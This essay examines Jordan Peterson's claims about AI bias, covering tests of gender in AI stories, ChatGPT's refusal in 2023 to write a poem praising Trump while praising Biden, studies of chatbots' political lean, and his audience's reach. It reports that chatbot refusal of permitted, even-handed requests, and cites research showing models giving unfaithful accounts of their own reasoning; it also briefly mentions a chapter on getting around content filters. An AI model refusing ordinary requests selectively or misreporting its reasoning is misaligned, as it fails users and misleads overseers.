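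The lean towards women does not extend to all stories. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models continue 23,800 stories about talking animals. Of the animals, 2.2 per cent were female, 40.6 per cent were male and the rest had no stated sex. People who completed a nearly identical story chose a female animal 13.4 per cent of the time, about six times as often as the models did. GPT-5.1, the newer of two OpenAI models in the study, made 65.2 per cent of its animals male, which does not fit Peterson's fear that OpenAI had set out to rewrite the story of man.

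Chen and colleagues found that the models' ranking of jobs from most male to most female matched popular stereotypes better than the actual workforce. The heroines in human stories are not especially feminist either. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024) compared stories by people and by GPT-3.5, and found that both associated female leads more with appearance and less with intellect than male leads.

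The heroine's name, "Elara", is the best clue to what happened. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four recent models, using simple requests such as "Write a story". "Elara" appeared in 13.1 per cent of them and "Elias" in 26.5 per cent, and just over half had a lighthouse. Yet "Elara" is almost absent from a collection of 2,700 recent novels. It is more common in the stories used for the later training of OLMo 3, an open model with public training data, but even there only 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained any of the eleven words most typical of AI fiction. A small part of this later training material had a large effect on what the models wrote, for reasons that are still unclear.

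Presumably nobody intended AI stories to feature so many lighthouse keepers, so later training can produce a strong, repeatable habit that nobody chose. Eight heroines in a row therefore do not show that anyone chose them. Repetition is also normal for these programs. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) reports that AI stories resemble one another far more than human ones do, especially when they come from the same model, and that the usual remedies help little. OpenAI may well have wanted more heroines, but Peterson's test cannot show whether they came from a deliberate policy or an accident of training.

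### Asking a machine for its motives

Peterson cited ChatGPT's own explanation as evidence of intent. He asked why it had first written a heroine, and whether this had to do with programming beyond what it had learned from text. It replied that gender had no effect on its decisions, and also that it had a commitment to diverse storytelling and a desire to challenge traditional norms. Peterson called the first claim a lie because the second contradicts it, and told the program that it should be ashamed of itself.

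ChatGPT's answer does contradict itself, but Peterson treated its two halves inconsistently. He dismissed the denial as a lie and accepted the talk of diverse storytelling as a confession of what ChatGPT's makers had done. If ChatGPT's account of itself is unreliable, the talk of diverse storytelling is no better evidence than the denial. His question had also mentioned female heroes and hidden programming, and a program that continues text plausibly would be likely to answer in those terms.

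Experiments give good reason to distrust models' accounts of their own reasoning. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) examined cases in which a hint in the question had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Lindsey's team found a simpler mismatch in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which added 36 and 59 by estimating the total along one path and working out the last digit along another. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as taught in school.

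Models may have some access to their own workings. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey planted a concept in a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer, named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. But Peterson asked a harder question, about what OpenAI's staff had done during training and why. A chatbot doesn't remember its training, and can report only what its training text or instructions contain about the process.

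People also invent reasons for what they do, and this isn't usually called lying if they believe those reasons. A lie requires an intention to mislead, and nothing in Peterson's exchange shows one. He acknowledged in a footnote that the heroines might come from training text that gives too much weight to recent, postmodern writing, rather than from a layer of propaganda. That explanation doesn't involve lying, but the body of the essay proceeds as if he had ruled it out.

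The essay drew few published reactions, even though Musk had agreed to publicise it. The Other Cheek, an Australian Christian site, reprinted it as *Jordan Peterson's new book* and added only the words "discussing the Bible without faith" to the headline, a comment on his theology rather than on the story test.

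## What did Peterson's audience learn about AI risk?

Nobody seems to have surveyed Peterson's listeners about AI, so the best evidence is what he told them and what others repeated. They mostly heard that chatbots are astonishingly useful and politically biased, and that people need to become wiser. They heard much less about how a powerful AI might escape human control. His complaint about bias reached one influential listener, Elon Musk, but there is no good evidence that Peterson changed conservative opinion on AI.

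### How many people heard him

Peterson's July 2024 interview with Musk is the only one of his AI conversations whose audience drew much press attention. The Express Tribune reported that it had 18 million views within hours. *Jordan Peterson and Elon Musk Interview*, an entry in the online meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme, gives 36.9 million after two days.

These figures greatly overstate how many people listened. TheWrap's *Trump's Elon Musk Interview Gets More Than 95 Million Views* explains that X counts a view whenever a logged-in user sees a post, even while scrolling past it, and can count the same person several times. Three weeks after Peterson's interview, Musk held a live audio conversation with Donald Trump, and the post sharing it reached 95.1 million views. The New York Times put the peak live audience at about 700,000, and TheWrap saw just over a million. If the ratio of peak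 audience to views was similar for Peterson's interview, between 270,000 and 390,000 people were watching at its peak. This is a rough guess, because people could also watch Peterson's video later.

Even people who watched the interview may not have noticed the part about AI. The reactions Know Your Meme collected are about Peterson's interruptions, his clothes, his attempt to persuade Musk to try an all-beef diet, and Musk's remarks about his transgender child. One clip of those remarks received over 62,000 likes in two days, more than Peterson's own post of the interview.

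Musk's agreement to publicise the "Demons of AI" essay is even weaker evidence. It shows that Peterson had access to a man with an enormous following, but it is unclear whether Musk did so or how many people read the essay as a result.

### What he told them

Peterson's 2023 interview with Brian Roemmele was his longest discussion of ChatGPT, and most of it was enthusiastic. By VoiceRank's chapter times, the chapter "The monsters we might be building" lasts about five minutes. According to the Petersonsphere transcript, it includes the story about the Bengali language, a discussion of hallucinations and an advertisement for health products. The chapter on getting around ChatGPT's content filters lasts about six minutes, and Peterson later returned to the filters, calling them an "idiot superego" added for ideological reasons.

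He also said that ChatGPT gave him the equivalent of a team of PhD-level researchers. He described apps that he and a former student had built to answer questions using the King James Bible and his own lectures, and he invited Roemmele to teach a course at his online academy. All this would have made a listener want to use the technology.

Peterson discussed loss of privacy at greater length than any other danger. He said that credit card companies already know a great deal about their customers, and that a government that could track every purchase would know more. He agreed with Roemmele that everyone would need a private AI as protection against the larger ones. He dismissed legislation as a "red herring", predicting that in 2030 lawmakers would still be legislating for 2016.

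Peterson spent less time on faked video and emotional attachment to chatbots, which he discussed mainly in his answer in London, Ontario. Hummel reported both warnings, and both Hummel and Mind Matters reported his call for wisdom to match power. Sympathetic outlets probably liked that call best, since it needs no technical knowledge and fits what Peterson says about other subjects. But AI was a small part of their interest in him. Of the fourteen articles on Mind Matters' *Jordan Peterson* page, only two are mainly about AI.

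Peterson's audience heard about the risk of losing control of AI largely from Musk. The Daily Wire's *Elon Musk Tells Jordan Peterson That AI Must Be Based On 'Pro-Human' Principles* included both this theme and the timeline for Musk's next chatbots in its headline. The Christian site Movieguide covered Musk's fears in *Elon Musk Favors Humans Over Machines, and That's Good News*, but wrongly said that he had founded OpenAI with Larry Page. Musk had told Peterson that his quarrel with Page convinced him Google needed a rival.

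Political slant probably got the most time of these five strands. It was a theme of the Roemmele interview, the "Demons of AI" essay and a widely shared test in which Peterson asked ChatGPT for poems.

### The poem about Trump

Accounts of the poem test differ. Chinook Observer's *Elon Musk reveals his greatest fear about artificial intelligence* (2023) describes a March 2023 post in which Peterson asked ChatGPT for poems about Trump and Joe Biden. The poem about Trump was mostly negative, and the one about Biden was positive.

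A supporter who uses the name Immanuel Can told a stronger version of the story on the forum of the magazine Philosophy Now. In *Trusting ChatGPT*, Immanuel Can (2024) wrote that the program refused to praise Trump but instantly praised Biden, and that it wrote the Trump poem only after Peterson asked it to imagine what another computer would write. One forum user found a post asking simply for a poem, while Immanuel Can pointed to one that used the word "laudatory", so Peterson may have tried both requests.

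ChatGPT did refuse to write a poem admiring Trump while writing one admiring Biden, whether or not Peterson remembered his own test correctly. Semafor's *How ChatGPT inadvertently learned to avoid talking about Trump* reports that a tweet showing this contrast had already drawn 29 million views. On January 31, 2023, Henry Brechter of AllSides, a company that rates media bias, opened a new account and immediately asked for both poems. AllSides' *Biased AI?* reports that ChatGPT wrote only the one admiring Biden. A writer for the conservative student news site The College Fix got the same result in *ChatGPT refuses to write poem admiring Trump, produces poem praising Biden*, and ChatGPT also refused to write a poem against gun control. Brookings' *The politics of AI* confirmed the contrast in mid-April, but by early May ChatGPT would write about Trump.

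These results are unlikely to be due to chance. If ChatGPT refused such requests at random, with the same probability q for both men, it would refuse a poem about Trump and write one about Biden with probability q(1 − q), which is at most a quarter. The probability that three independent tests would all come out that way is at most 1 in 64. This overstates the evidence, because people who got both poems had less reason to write about it, but that problem applies less to Brookings, which was checking somebody else's claim.

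When the forum discussed the story in April 2024, two users, Atla and Harbal, asked ChatGPT for a Trump poem and got one immediately. Harbal wondered whether Peterson was any more trustworthy than ChatGPT, and another user suggested that Peterson had misremembered or mistyped. Immanuel Can replied that OpenAI might have changed the program. He also called Peterson "an extraordinarily forthcoming individual" who had been honest even when it hurt him, and asked what reason anyone had to doubt him.

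Immanuel Can was right that a test in 2024 could not refute one from a year earlier, as the change Brookings noticed shows. But the appeal to candour was unnecessary, because strangers had already reproduced ChatGPT's refusal. It also could not explain why ChatGPT refused, which was the more important question.

OpenAI's researchers regarded such refusals as mistakes, according to Semafor. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told The College Fix that the company had "deliberately retrained" ChatGPT towards the left. The refusals suggest how preference training could produce this result without an order to protect Biden. In *Political Bias in ChatGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the program declined to glorify people involved in "divisive or harmful actions". Atla relayed a similar refusal to praise Richard Nixon, which cited Watergate. Applying even a neutral-sounding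 rule against praising wrongdoers to politicians requires a judgement about who the wrongdoers are.

Forum members disagreed about that judgement. Atla thought that Trump was unethical and that ChatGPT had therefore been right the first time. Immanuel Can answered that the next programmer might favour Trump, and that nobody should be able to impose prejudices on the public under the guise of information technology. This is the best argument for taking Peterson's complaint seriously, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of Trump.

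### Do chatbots lean left?

Two poems cannot establish a general political lean, but larger studies found one. In an early paper cited by Brookings, Jochen Hartmann and other German researchers gave ChatGPT 630 political statements, mostly from German and Dutch guides that match voters with parties. Its answers were closest to those of the Greens in both countries, and the researchers concluded that it had a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation".

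Chatbots' political lean seems to come largely from the later stage of training. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with American opinion surveys. Models trained only on text were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while training on human feedback moved OpenAI's models towards the views of liberal, well-educated people. David Rozado gave eleven political tests to 24 chatbots for *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024). Most scored left of centre. Models without the later training scored near the centre, but their answers were often incoherent. He also showed that a modest amount of extra training could move a model left or right.

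Political quizzes are a crude measure, however. Paul Röttger and colleagues showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that models gave different answers when the researchers reworded the questions or let the models reply freely instead of choosing an option. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall avoided this problem by asking more than 10,000 Americans to rate ordinary answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. The raters saw nearly all the models as leaning left on 18 of the questions, and many Democrats agreed. Asking a model to be neutral reduced the slant they saw.

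By late 2025 the companies were running something like Peterson's poem test on a large scale. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests, one from each side of an issue, and checked whether models treated the two alike. OpenAI's GPT-5 treated them alike 89 per cent of the time, Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 94 per cent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97 per cent. Anthropic had an interest in the result and used its own model as the judge, but Claude did not score highest. A model can treat paired requests equally and still be biased in which facts it mentions.

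Peterson was therefore right that the ChatGPT of 2023 leaned left, and probably right about which stage of training caused it. The studies do not show that anyone intended the lean as propaganda. Raters' preferences, cautious rules about offensive content and a company's politics could each produce similar answers.

### The case for listening to a celebrity

Peterson's supporters have a better argument for his reach than for his expertise. In the forum thread about self-driving cars, his critic thought a layman's opinion counts for little. His defender valued celebrities for reaching people whom experts do not, which he or she said happens partly because admirers simply accept what celebrities say.

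Peterson has no special knowledge of AI, so his belief that it is dangerous is hardly evidence that it is. But someone who never reads AI researchers may hear about the danger from him first. The Spectator Australia, in a disappointed article about him, still credited him with "inspiring a generation of lost souls". People who feel he has helped them will probably listen to him on AI too.

That trust is useful only when what he tells listeners is accurate. Those who accept his warnings because they admire him will also accept his story about a machine that learned a language in a morning. The defence works best for the everyday dangers he described in London, which listeners could watch for in their own lives. His worry about lonely people and chatbots was well judged. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people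 a week, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it.

Peterson's warnings about loss of control were less useful to his audience. He told them that engineers did not understand what sort of monsters they were building and that lawmakers would never catch up. A listener who believed both claims could buy a private AI or try to become a better person, but had little reason to support safety testing or legislation.

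### Did he move conservative opinion?

Musk is the one documented case of Peterson's influence. On October 31, 2023, he told Joe Rogan that ChatGPT was "pretty woke" and cited Peterson's poems as evidence, according to the Chinook Observer. Rogan called the poems "a little sketchy". Musk went further than Peterson's test, arguing that an AI with the wrong values might conclude, like the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction movement, that the world would be better without people, and then bring that about.

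Peterson gave Musk an example for an opinion Musk already held. Musk had warned about dangerous AI for years, and he had called the earlier viral poem "a serious concern" the previous winter, before Peterson's post. Still, Musk brought a complaint about biased poetry to Rogan's very large audience as an argument about human extinction.

Republican politicians later made the accusation of bias too. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* reports that congressman Jim Jordan subpoenaed 16 technology companies in March 2025 in an inquiry into the Biden administration. That July, Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government. Neither man is known to have acted because of Peterson, and conservative media had published many similar examples since early 2023.

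The American right was divided on AI risk in 2025 and 2026. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Marc Andreessen, whom Peterson hosted in January 2025, had called the fear of AI deciding to kill humanity a category error. The political writer Michael Lind made a more moderate case in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (UnHerd, 2026). He argued that AI is a tool with different uses in different industries, so existing laws, with some changes, can deal with it. He noted that Trump and Lina Khan, a leading regulator under Biden, had reached similar conclusions.

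Others on the right were alarmed. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and a Democrat proposed compulsory federal testing of advanced AI. In October the broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. None of the three is known to have credited Peterson. Peterson shares their alarm, but his contempt for legislation puts him closer to their opponents on policy.

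Polls show little sign that Peterson made Republicans more worried about AI. They were already the more worried party in 2021, before his remarks about ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*. By June 2025 the parties were about equally worried, with 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats more concerned than excited.

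In 2026, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think AI was advancing too quickly. YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) found in early summer that 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought so. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a wider gap, 76 per cent to 54 per cent, in an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults that September. The polls used different samples and questions, so the lower Republican figure does not prove that Republicans had become less concerned over the summer.

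These figures don't rule out an effect on Peterson's own followers, a small, international group, and Republicans might have been even less worried without him. But party loyalty is a more obvious influence on the national numbers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) notes that Trump opposed slowing AI down because of competition with China. *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew, 2026) reports that, with Trump in office, Democrats went from less to more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively.

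The AP-NORC poll question closest to Peterson's fears was how important it is for the government to keep AI under human control. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important, and Republicans were about as likely to say so as Democrats. Most Republicans therefore want the government to do something Peterson told his listeners it could not do.
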